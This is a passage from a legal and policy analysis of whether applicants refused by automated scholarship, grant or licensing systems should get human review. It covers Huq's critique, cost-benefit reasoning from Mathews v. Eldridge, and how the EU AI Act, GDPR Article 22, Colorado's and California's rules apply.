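The evidence on overrides is strong for prediction, the task it measured. A probation officer who raises a risk score is usually trusting her own impression over a formula, and nobody can check the answer until years later. A scholarship reviewer has a different task when she adds up the earnings on a bank statement that the software misread, and the studies give little reason to expect her to do worse than the software. The sentencing example is even weaker evidence about appeals. It concerned the original sentence, and Huq acknowledges that a difference between judges does not prove that either is wrong.

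For judgements of merit, however, his warning fits the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial, in which none of the restored proposals reached the final interviews. The checkers gave a second opinion without any new evidence from the applicants.

Huq's own essay includes an example more favourable to human involvement. Between 2013 and 2015, a fraud detection system called MiDAS tagged 40,195 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent, and about 85% of the tags were false. When human decision-makers worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. Psyche presents this as little better than flipping a coin. That rate is dreadful, but it is roughly half the rate for the machine alone. The comparison suggests that the benefit of human involvement depends heavily on how bad the system is, though it does not prove that the people caused the improvement, since they may have handled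 different kinds of claim.

### What a review costs, and when it is worth it

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the standard American authority on how much procedure is enough. A state agency asked a disabled worker named Eldridge about his health, obtained medical reports and concluded that he could work again. It told him why and let him reply in writing before his benefits ended. He could get a full hearing afterwards, but the wait was more than a year. The Court held, six to two, that this was sufficient because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, medical reports were easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty, and Eldridge would receive back payments if he won. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge's family had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were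 sleeping in one bed.

The Court named three factors to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Courts do not calculate with these factors, but they have the shape of an inequality. Write p₀ for the probability that a refusal is wrong without a review, p₁ for the probability that it is still wrong after one, L for the applicant's loss and C for the cost of the review. The review is worth having if

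(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose that 25 of every 100 refused students who ask for a review deserved the $5,000 scholarship, and that five of those 25 still go without it afterwards. Review then lowers the probability of error by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000 per review. If a review costs $150, the average net benefit is $850. The $5,000 payment is not a cost of the review, because the state owed that money under its own rules. The programme would break even if only 3% of reviews corrected an error.

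Mistaken reversals reduce the benefit. If the reviewer also gives the scholarship to five ineligible students in every 100 reviews, the average benefit per review falls by $250, to $600. The review stops being worthwhile only when she wrongly pays 17 students for every 20 she rightly pays. Huq's Elizabeth Taylors are a real cost, but in a scheme where documents can be checked, they would have to succeed remarkably often to outweigh the benefit.

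The result also depends on which refusals the programme reviews. Suppose only 80 of its 4,000 refusals were wrong. Reviewing them all would cost $600,000 and recover at most $400,000 in scholarships. If 200 students ask for a review and 40 of them deserved the money, reviewing those 200 cases costs $30,000 and recovers $200,000. Reviews on request can therefore pay for themselves where reviewing every refusal would not, although the other 40 wrongly refused students get nothing because they never ask.

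The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed over reversal rates. Those who wanted more hearings pointed out that 58.6% of decisions appealed after a first reconsideration were reversed. Reversals made up 12.2% of all decisions to end benefits, and only 3.3% without those made at the quick reconsideration stage. The U.S. Supreme Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first official had misjudged the original file.

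The Court also warned that money spent protecting people who are probably ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". This is literally true for a scholarship fund with a fixed budget, where the 200 reviews cost as much as six scholarships.

### When someone else would lose the award

In a competitive selection with a fixed number of awards, the $5,000 that a successful appellant gains is $5,000 that another student loses. These amounts cancel out, leaving only the value of giving the award to the right person. If the programme puts that value at $500, the same fall in error is worth 0.2 × $500 = $100, which is less than the $150 cost of the review. The net benefit is even lower if the programme has already announced the winners, because a student who loses an award after turning down another offer may be worse off than if she had never won.

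Large awards can still justify a review. A grant from the "la Caixa" Foundation averages about €800,000. If the better of two teams would do research worth 5% more, choosing that team adds €40,000 in value, and a review that improved one choice in a hundred would be worth €400 on average. That would pay for someone to check whether a reviewer misread the budget, though perhaps not for a new expert panel.

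A new panel might not improve the choice anyway. The British reviewers whom Yusuf compared agreed only weakly with one another, so a new score depends partly on chance. If 20 nearly equal proposals fall just below the funding line and five of the teams appeal, one or two may rise above the line by luck when they are rescored. The other 15 would miss that chance only because they didn't appeal.

These difficulties are much smaller when software removes an applicant before the panel reads the proposals. If a filter wrongly discards a proposal, as may have happened to some of CRANE's applicants, a reviewer can put it back among those the panel will read. This slightly lowers the other teams' chances of winning, but none of them loses an award. A guaranteed review therefore makes sense for errors of fact and for early automated removals, but the case for a guaranteed second opinion on merit is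 weak.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

If a system never made a mistake, the accuracy argument would give refused applicants no reason to see a human. Many people would still feel that something was missing, and they might cite dignity, accountability or the value of a result that people can accept.

The argument from dignity is that someone whose future is at stake should be able to speak to a person who can understand what the decision means to her. Huq replies that meeting an official can be humiliating. The official may be in a hurry or dislike the applicant, and she may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger. Welfare claimants in particular might prefer a machine, which does not look down on anyone. He also suspects that the wish for a human is partly a matter of taste, which today's children may not share. These are strong objections to compulsory interviews.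 They are weaker objections to review on request, because an applicant who would rather deal only with the software does not have to ask for a review.

Solove and Matsumi are concerned instead that automation changes the decision itself. Decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, and automated systems tend to replace what cannot be measured with what can. A scholarship for "resilience", for instance, might become one for essays that resemble earlier winners' essays. If so, it would be better to have people judge resilience from the start than to add an appeal at the end, which would address the problem indirectly.

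Accountability provides a stronger reason. Huq observes that automated decisions do rest on human reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. Officials may even find reasons written into code harder to bend than a court's reasons. But a designer's general reasons do not explain why a program counted this family's savings as earnings. Someone at the organisation that deployed the program has to be able to admit the mistake and commit the organisation to correcting it.

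The claim about acceptance is partly empirical. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people who feel officials heard them out and treated them fairly are more willing to comply afterwards, although, as Huq notes, later work has challenged the evidence. Even if the effect is real, it is an awkward argument for an appeal, because a reviewer who listened kindly but never changed a decision might also make wrongly refused students more content. Public attitudes may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a short essay on Huq's article, suggests that people may eventually call for decisions by AI.

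### Repairing the system instead

Huq asks what a "human decision" could be, given that people design, train and adjust every AI decision system. He concludes that demanding one makes sense only if it means human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. He then argues that this is usually the wrong place to spend money. If a model lacks an important fact about applicants, the deployer should add it instead. Correcting single cases may delay that repair, because it makes a bad system easier to tolerate. He borrows the phrase "undue process" from another legal scholar to describe an additional human step that raises the overall error rate.

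Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. The system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the ordinary standards of its industry, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the usual statistical meaning of calibration, which is that, for example, 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out as predicted. He admits that the details need more work. In Psyche, he adds that compulsory audits or an ombudsman should enforce the right, and that designers should have to justify their choices in light of the best available technology. His main article deals only with decisions by the state, so applying the proposal to private foundations is an extension.

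Audits would have helped in several cases in this field. An auditor who compared 200 extracted incomes with the original bank statements would probably discover the savings problem faster than individual complaints would reveal it, and could protect families who never thought of appealing. But even a well-calibrated system misjudges some people. A program that is right about 98% of 10,000 applicants is still wrong about 200, and its accuracy doesn't help a student who can prove she is one of them. An audit next spring would also come too late to help her pay this autumn's fees.

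Huq's own limits on machine decisions would exclude machines from deciding a good part of competitive selection for scholarships and grants. He would not use machines where there is no sound measure of what the decision is meant to identify, as in evaluating teachers, or to decide ethical questions. Research promise is much harder to measure than family income, and the Spanish foundation's models predict experts' scores, which is not the same as predicting good research.

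Danielle Citron, another American law professor, had proposed a less drastic change more than a decade earlier. US administrative law traditionally separates making a rule, in which the public can take part, from applying it to one person, who gets notice and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automation merges the two and that the old procedures cannot repair the damage. The scholarship program's software, for example, has in effect created a new rule by counting transfers as earnings. No official adopted that rule and the public had no chance to object to it, yet it decides thousands of cases. A hearing for one student would show only how the rule affected her.

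Citron proposes an inquisitorial model, in which officials have to look for the facts themselves. In an adversarial hearing, each side presents its case, so the outcome depends on how well a refused student can argue against an agency. Citron wants careful inquisitorial quality control, along with measures that make the rules inside the software more visible and accurate. She presents this as a partial replacement for adversarial procedures, which leaves room for individual hearings.

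Combining audits with appeals seems better than choosing between them. Huq himself allows that individual reviews might help diagnose faults in a system. If a reviewer finds that the software misread one family's transfers, the programme can search the other 3,999 refusals for the same pattern. This also changes the cost calculation, because a $150 review that uncovers a fault affecting 40 other students is worth far more than the single $5,000 scholarship it restores.

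### Could a second AI do the review?

AI models now match or exceed people at many kinds of assessment. By March 2023, a version of ChatGPT had passed the uniform bar exam for American lawyers. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, this made lawyers pay particular attention to calls for a right to human decisions. The post also draws from Huq the lesson that we should always ask whether an automated system is better. That question applies to reviews as well as first decisions.

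The first three premises don't require the reviewer to be human. Older scoring systems could process only fixed inputs, so only a person could consider the student's explanation. A current language model can read her letter, compare both bank statements and recalculate the income. It could also explain the result. Huq suggested in 2020 that another program might give the best explanation of a complicated algorithm.

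A machine review might also be very cheap. At an assumed price of $1 each, the scholarship programme could have a second model check all 4,000 refusals for $4,000, less than the cost of 27 human reviews. Correcting a single error would cover that cost. Because nobody would have to request a review, the programme would also find wrongly refused students who lack the confidence or time to appeal. This is a good answer to Huq's worry that appeals favour the wealthy.

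A second model can repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about five of every 100 applicants. The second will correct nearly all of the first one's mistakes if their errors are unrelated, but none if both misread the same unusual bank statements. Its overall accuracy is 95% in either case, so a deployer learns little from that figure. The deployer needs to test the second model on refusals known to be wrong, to see how many it corrects, and on refusals known to be right, to see how many it reverses.

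Human reviewers should have to pass the same test, because they too may repeat the software's error. If a second model reliably corrected more wrong refusals than trained staff did, and made no more mistaken awards, then under a rule that only people may reconsider the evidence, some students would miss out on scholarships they should have received. Colorado's new law nevertheless restricts the use of AI in the reviews it requires.

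The deployer would still have a reason to keep a person at the end of the process, which is accountability. The student might want to argue that both models apply the income rule wrongly, or that the rule's wording does not match its intent. A third model could assess that argument, perhaps very well, but the programme would still need an official who had the authority to change the rule and pay the money, and who could not blame the software for the refusal.

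## Which decisions the law covers, and when a machine counts as having made them

A refused student has a legal right to human review only if a law covers the kind of decision she received and, under most such laws, only if the software contributed enough to that decision.

The relevant rules come from the EU, Colorado and California. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which places duties on those who build and use AI. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions, which come under its consumer privacy law, take effect the same day.

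### Scholarships, grants and licences under the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves many of its duties, including human oversight, for high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that make stand-alone software high-risk. Point 3, on education, has four of them:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an educational or vocational institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
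- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Point 5(a) adds systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list in Annex III is exhaustive and does not mention scholarships, research grants or professional licences, so it covers decisions about them only if they fall under a listed use.

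Need-based scholarships fit the Act best. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that assesses eligibility for a scholarship from a person's income, expenses and family size, much as the invented state programme does. The Commission reasons that financial assistance determines access to an educational institution. That is true for a student who cannot enrol without the $5,000. But the draft also describes access as whether a person may enrol, and a student without a scholarship is still allowed to enrol. A court could therefore read the Act more narrowly than the Commission does.

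A merit prize for enrolled students is less clearly covered, because students who don't win it are not kept out of the institution. A private foundation might also argue that it does not use its software "in the context of or within" an educational institution, a condition the draft applies to everything in point 3.

Some student grants may count as public benefits instead. The draft describes these as benefits that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Its examples include sickness, unemployment and housing benefits but not student grants. A state grant for living costs, like the Dutch one, is similar enough to these examples that there is a good case for counting it as a public benefit. A foundation that gives away its own money on its own behalf falls outside point 5(a), even if its applicants are poor.

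Research grants do not fit easily into the high-risk categories, because a scientist who wants money for a project is not seeking admission to anything and does not usually need the grant to live on. A doctoral fellowship that comes with a place on a programme could count as access to education. A fellowship that pays a salary might fall under point 4, on employment, which the Commission reads broadly enough to include freelancers whose access to work depends on an AI system. But screening project proposals, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, is probably not high-risk, however large the awards.

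Whether the law covers AI used in professional licensing depends on the stage. If a medical school uses AI to grade its final exams, the system evaluates learning outcomes, and the draft mentions the award of a qualification as one purpose of such evaluations. Software that watches candidates during a certification exam is monitoring a test. A licensing board that only checks documents and decides who may practise is a different case, because it doesn't teach and may not be an educational institution. Point 4 refers to "access to self-employment", which fits what a licence gives a dentist, but the uses listed under it concern recruiting, selecting and managing people for work, and granting a licence does none of these.

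### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some systems perform a listed use but have little effect on the result. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a developer (a "provider" in the Act) exempt such a system if it meets one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by level of study. It may improve work that a person has already completed, such as by checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording. It may detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly, as long as it does not change those decisions without proper human review. Or it may prepare for an assessment, such as by indexing or translating documents.

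The developer makes this assessment itself. It cannot rely on an official signing off on every refusal, because the European Commission holds that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A person's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is minor.

The draft exempts software that extracts data from application documents and puts them into a usable format, on the ground that this preparatory work has no relevant impact on the decision. For the student with the misread bank statement, however, the extraction determined the outcome. The draft partly addresses this problem by treating AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A programme that buys a statement reader and an eligibility checker as a package could not exempt the reader alone. A company that sells a general-purpose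 statement reader might still not be covered, since its product has no high-risk purpose of its own.

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task, so none of the four exemptions applies to it. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, performance, reliability or behaviour. Predicting from an essay who will do well at university is profiling, but sorting people by age is not necessarily. The Commission expects that AI systems used in education will often profile people, so few tools that judge applicants are likely to be exempt.

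The draft's own examples are not entirely consistent on this. It exempts a tool that a human supervisor uses to confirm a suspicion of cheating during an online test, although the tool compares the student's typing and other behaviour with known patterns of misconduct. That looks very much like an evaluation of behaviour, so the profiling rule would seem to apply.

The European Commission may still correct such examples in its draft guidelines, which it published on 19 May 2026 and opened for consultation until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Even so, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission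 guidelines classification high risk AI systems* treats them as a strong indication of how the Commission is likely to assess systems. The duties for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027, so they will not help anyone a programme refuses this winter.

### The lists in Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates consequential decisions in seven "covered domains", including education enrolment or an "education opportunity", employment, financial or lending services, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision is consequential if it relates to the provision of something in these domains, or to a person's access to it, eligibility for it, selection for it or compensation for it. The law can therefore cover both deciding who is eligible for a programme that pays everyone below an income limit and selecting the winners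 of a competition for ten fellowships.

The Act does not define an education opportunity. A scholarship that allows someone to study probably counts as one, but a project grant for an established scientist probably does not. The grant is also unlikely to fall under the employment domain, which requires a job that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, because a funder rarely has that relationship with a grant holder. A licence to practise does not meet the employment test either, because it does not create such a relationship. The licence might count as an essential government service, but the Act describes a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a state licensing board could dispute that it fits that description.

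California's rules also cover education, but they will reach few of the organisations that award scholarships. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. California's privacy law generally does not apply to non-profits, so it does not cover most foundations and universities. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and includes non-profits.

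### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision in any field that is based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a research grant can therefore qualify if it affects the researcher seriously enough. Two sets of court rulings have made it much harder for deployers to avoid the word "solely" by having an employee press the final button.

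The first is the Court of Justice's judgment of December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to meet future payments, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied a number. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

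Scholarship schemes can divide the work in the same way. If a company scores the essays and a foundation rejects nearly everyone below 60 points, the law may treat the company's score as the decision, even though a foundation employee signs each letter. The Court did not say how often the user of a score must follow it for the score to count as the decision. The "la Caixa" Foundation's checkers overruled more than a third of their system's flags, so a flagged application was far from certain to be refused. A programme that confirms all 4,000 of its software's refusals is much closer to the lender's position.

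Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' involvement was hardly more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. In parallel litigation against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam courts classed deductions its software made from drivers' earnings as solely automated because no person took part in them.

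An official who approves 4,000 refusals as a single list does even less than Uber said its employees did. If an official opens the student's bank statement, adds up the earnings and can reverse the refusal, Article 22 does not cover the decision, even if she adds incorrectly. Many arrangements fall between these two, and nobody outside the organisation can observe them, so a refused applicant may have to start a dispute just to learn whether the right applied to her.

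California's test is similar but more explicit. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement has three requirements: the person must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to reach a different result. The official with the list does not meet the second requirement, regardless of her authority.

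### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado set a much lower threshold. Its Act applies if the software's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people or by constraining the choice. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

Virginia Tech replaced only the second of its two essay readers with an AI model. If a Colorado university did the same, its human readers would probably satisfy the European and Californian tests, so neither set of rules would treat the decision as the machine's. But the model's score would still count as a real factor in who gets in under Colorado's test.

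The tech industry association CCIA (2026) objected that this threshold is significantly lower than California's. It wanted the state to presume that a general-purpose AI tool does not trigger the Act when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the tool's output.

On 19 November 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules that presume software materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed that output before or during the decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules' example from hiring. A manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The rules presume that the scores materially influenced the decision because the manager saw them.

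The employer in this example can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. According to Staney, the relevant evidence includes whether the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject

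Evidence that the deployer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps its rebuttal, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has none.

For a scholarship programme, this depends largely on records. A log showing that a reader opened the essay and the transcript, spent 12 minutes on them and wrote her own assessment would be useful, but a signature at the bottom of a list would not. The item on inconsistent decisions needs more care. The Spanish checkers could point to dozens of reversals, but a programme whose software is nearly always right would have few, however carefully its staff read the files.

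The presumption was contentious from the start. In August, the state invited comments on two alternative standards, both of which presumed influence in certain circumstances and allowed a rebuttal. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that the second would make it easier for deployers to show that a tool falls outside the Act. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for a presumption no wider than the statute (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pressed for stronger rules overall.

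The Chamber has a point about the text, since the Act requires that the output be a factor in the decision and affect its outcome, and a manager can see a score and ignore it. But a refused applicant could almost never prove that the manager relied on the score, while the employer can keep a record of what the manager read. If applicants had the burden of proof, the Act would apply mainly to deployers who admitted relying on their software. The presumption is also fairly mild, since a deployer whose staff actually examine the evidence should be able to rebut it.

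A more serious objection is that a successful rebuttal removes the Act's protection. Suppose a reader spends 12 minutes on a student's file and overlooks the same savings transfers that the software missed. The programme can show that the review was real, so under the Act the software did not materially influence the refusal, and the student has no right to a second look. The GDPR and California's rules have the same effect. All three rest on the assumption that a later human review is less necessary when a human took part in the first decision. That may be true on average, but not for a student whose file the human misread.

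Staney notes that the Colorado rules are adopted but not yet final. A court order has also suspended enforcement of the Act while the AI company xAI challenges it.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the four tests to five common uses of software. It assumes that each organisation is large enough and in the right place for the law to apply, and that the decision significantly affects the applicant. Several answers are predictions because no court has yet decided such cases.

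| Case | EU AI Act: high-risk? | GDPR: solely automated? | Colorado: covered? | California: human replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grade cut-off in a spreadsheet | No, it is not AI | Yes, if nobody checks the refusals | Possibly, if nobody analyses the sheet | Yes, if nobody checks the refusals |
| Language model that only summarises essays | No, if readers also open the essays | Probably not | No | Probably not |
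| Ranking that cuts 800 grant proposals to 80 | Probably not | Yes for the 720, if nobody reads them | Probably not, because of the subject | Yes, but the subject is probably not covered |
| Fraud flag that delays a student grant | Probably, if the grant is public and the tool is AI | Possibly, if payment stops automatically | Probably not | Only if payment stops automatically |
| AI-writing detector that triggers a hearing | Probably not | Not if the hearing is genuine | Probably, if the penalty affects enrolment | Not if the hearing is genuine |

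Suppose a university's spreadsheet marks every applicant with an average below 3.5 as refused. The AI Act does not apply, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. For the same reason, it probably would not have applied to DUO's points system in the Netherlands. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so a decision can be solely automated whether it comes from a formula or a neural network. Colorado's law excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. If the university sends the refusals without anyone analysing the spreadsheet, the first condition is not met, and the law may cover the cut-off.

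Colorado excludes tools that only summarise information for human review, as long as they produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. The Act does not expressly require the reader to open the original essay. The Commission's draft is stricter in a comparable case. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, provided that the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition is sensible because a student could lose a scholarship if a summary leaves out her two years of caring for a sick parent, even if the summary contains no judgement about her. A summary that describes her as "lacking leadership" does contain a judgement, and would probably count as profiling in the EU and as an inference in Colorado.

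In the **ranking** case, software picks 80 of 800 research proposals and a panel reads only those, so the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 720. This is the clearest case of machine influence among the five, but the AI Act and Colorado's Act probably don't cover it, because research grants don't fit well into either law's list. The GDPR may still apply, but it protects individuals, so a named researcher whose fellowship application fails has a stronger claim than a university that applied for a laboratory's budget. If the 800 were applying for scholarships instead, Colorado's Act would very probably apply, and so would the EU's high-risk category if the scholarships determined who could study.

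The Commission's draft lists a system that flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation as high-risk, even though an official decides what happens next, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to credit scoring, not to public benefits. Colorado's Act, by contrast, excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The exclusion also mentions controls required by state or federal law, and it is unclear whether it covers only those. The Act's main definition of an adverse outcome covers decisions that deny, end, reduce or restrict access, but does not mention postponing it. If Colorado had a scheme like DUO's, the Act might not cover a risk score that led an inspector to visit a student's home.

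A university in Colorado might call its AI-writing detector part of "routine academic administration", which the Act also excludes. But that exclusion covers only processes that do not materially influence a consequential decision, so it adds little to the general test. If a disciplinary panel sees that a detector attributed 84% of an essay to AI and then excludes the student, the percentage seems to be a score that the rules presume mattered. The university could rebut this by showing that the panel examined drafts and questioned the student. Opening the hearing is probably not an adverse outcome in itself.

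In the EU, the detector probably falls outside the high-risk category because it runs after a student has submitted her essay. Annex III covers monitoring "during tests", and the Commission's draft leaves out plagiarism checks on submitted essays because they involve no live supervision. Software that monitors a student's typing during an exam is high-risk, although either kind of software can start a case that ends in her exclusion.

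## The right to contest a decision under European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

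A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must offer the person at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If the deployer relies on a law instead, that law must supply the safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify which ones. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from a European research project, holds that such a law should provide at least the same three. This matters most to people who apply to public agencies, which usually act under a specific law.

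The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. A provider of scholarships for disabled students could not let software alone decide applications based on medical documents unless the applicants explicitly consented or a law allowed it for reasons of substantial public interest.

None of the three exceptions fits a scholarship scheme perfectly. An award agreement may well be a contract, but the scheme must also show that automation is necessary. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would also be effective. The guidelines do allow that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. But one person could check the invented scholarship programme's 4,000 refusals in a little over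 eight weeks, so a public agency or a large foundation would find it hard to argue that human review is impossible.

Consent has a different weakness, because it must be freely given. An applicant has little choice if she must either accept the possibility of automated refusal or give up the scholarship. The deployer would have a stronger case that she consented freely if she could tick a box to have a person assess her application instead, without any disadvantage.

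### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

The idea of a right to contest automated decisions is older than the GDPR. A French law of January 1978 gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. It also barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's conduct solely from an automated profile, and barred courts from basing such judgments on one at all.

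Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule on solely automated decisions to all member states. It covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work, and its only example of a safeguard was letting the person give her point of view. The GDPR added the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, as well as the exception for consent.

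Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject to" a decision, so lawyers disagreed over whether it was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) wrote in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences for deployers as well as the people concerned. If it were only a right, the scholarship programme could refuse 4,000 students automatically and wait to see who objected, and students who had never heard of Article 22 would get no protection from it. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that the provision is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it.

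### What counts as meaningful intervention

Article 22 does not apply if the deployer meaningfully involves a human before the decision. If the decision is automated, a person who is refused can demand meaningful human involvement afterwards. The regulators' guidelines apply much the same test in both cases.

According to PANELFIT's summary of the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. An employee who sees only "income $78,000, ineligible" cannot do this for the student with the misread bank statement. The employee would need the original statement, the student's evidence that $26,000 of the recorded income came from her parents' savings account, and permission to replace the figure and reverse the refusal without rerunning the software.

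In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on practical advice about human intervention and drew attention to reviewers' working conditions. Time pressure or a confusing screen can lead reviewers to follow the software, whatever formal powers they have. A programme that allows 30 seconds per file would therefore find it hard to defend its reviews as meaningful.

PANELFIT also calls for the reviewer to be able to correct biases that the machine may have introduced. This is hard for a reviewer who has only one file. The bias in DUO's checks, for example, showed up only in figures for many students, and a right to contest one decision does not oblige anyone to collect such figures.

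Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest amounts to more than human intervention or a general objection to the result, and treats it as the most important of a person's tools against automated decisions. He rejects a reading of Article 22(3) in which human intervention and contestation are a single event, where the student writes in and someone looks at her file again. In his view, deployers should design their systems from the start so that people can challenge them. For the student, this would mean that the programme had to keep a record of which transactions it counted as income. A reviewer could then respond to her argument about the transfers instead of only telling her that her application had been checked again.

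### What Article 22 leaves open

Article 22 sets no deadline for the review. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a deployer must normally tell a person within one month what it has done about her request, but it can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many others. If the student asked for a review on 15 August, the programme might have until 15 November, well after term had started. It's debatable whether the deployer must finish the review in that time or only report that it has begun. The review is free unless the deployer can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

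The reviewer does not have to be independent. The GDPR refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, so an employee of the scholarship programme can do the review. Nothing in Article 22 expressly stops the official who approved the list of refusals from reviewing them as well. A sensible programme would choose someone else, because an official who signed 4,000 letters without reading the files may be reluctant to admit mistakes.

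*SCHUFA* makes it less clear whom an applicant should ask for a review. If a company's score counts as the automated decision, the company owes the applicant human intervention on that score. But its employees can only correct the score, and the foundation that bought it still has to decide whether to fund the applicant.

A request for review does not suspend the refusal, so a programme can give the money to others in the meantime. Article 22 also does not specify what the deployer owes a student who turns out to be right. In an eligibility decision, the right to contest should lead to a new decision, because it would make little sense if the reviewer could recognise the refusal as wrong and leave it in place. The GDPR does not specify what should happen in a competitive selection where all the awards have already been given out. A court might award the student compensation for damage caused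 by a breach of the regulation, but an inaccurate refusal is not automatically a breach.

### When a person took part in the decision

*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention". If a person really took part in the decision to refuse an applicant, the applicant therefore has to find another way to contest it.

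National administrative law usually provides a right to contest a public body's decision. In the Netherlands, people generally have six weeks to object to an agency's decision, and the agency must then reconsider it. That right does not depend on how the agency reached the decision, so students could object to DUO's fines even though its staff had chosen whom to investigate. French law goes further by prohibiting administrations from deciding administrative appeals solely by automated processing, even where the law allowed a machine to make the initial decision.

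These routes are weaker for challenging judgements of merit. Under Dutch law, for instance, candidates cannot appeal to the administrative courts against an examiner's assessment of their knowledge. Private foundations are mostly outside administrative law, so their applicants depend on whatever appeal the foundation offers, if any.

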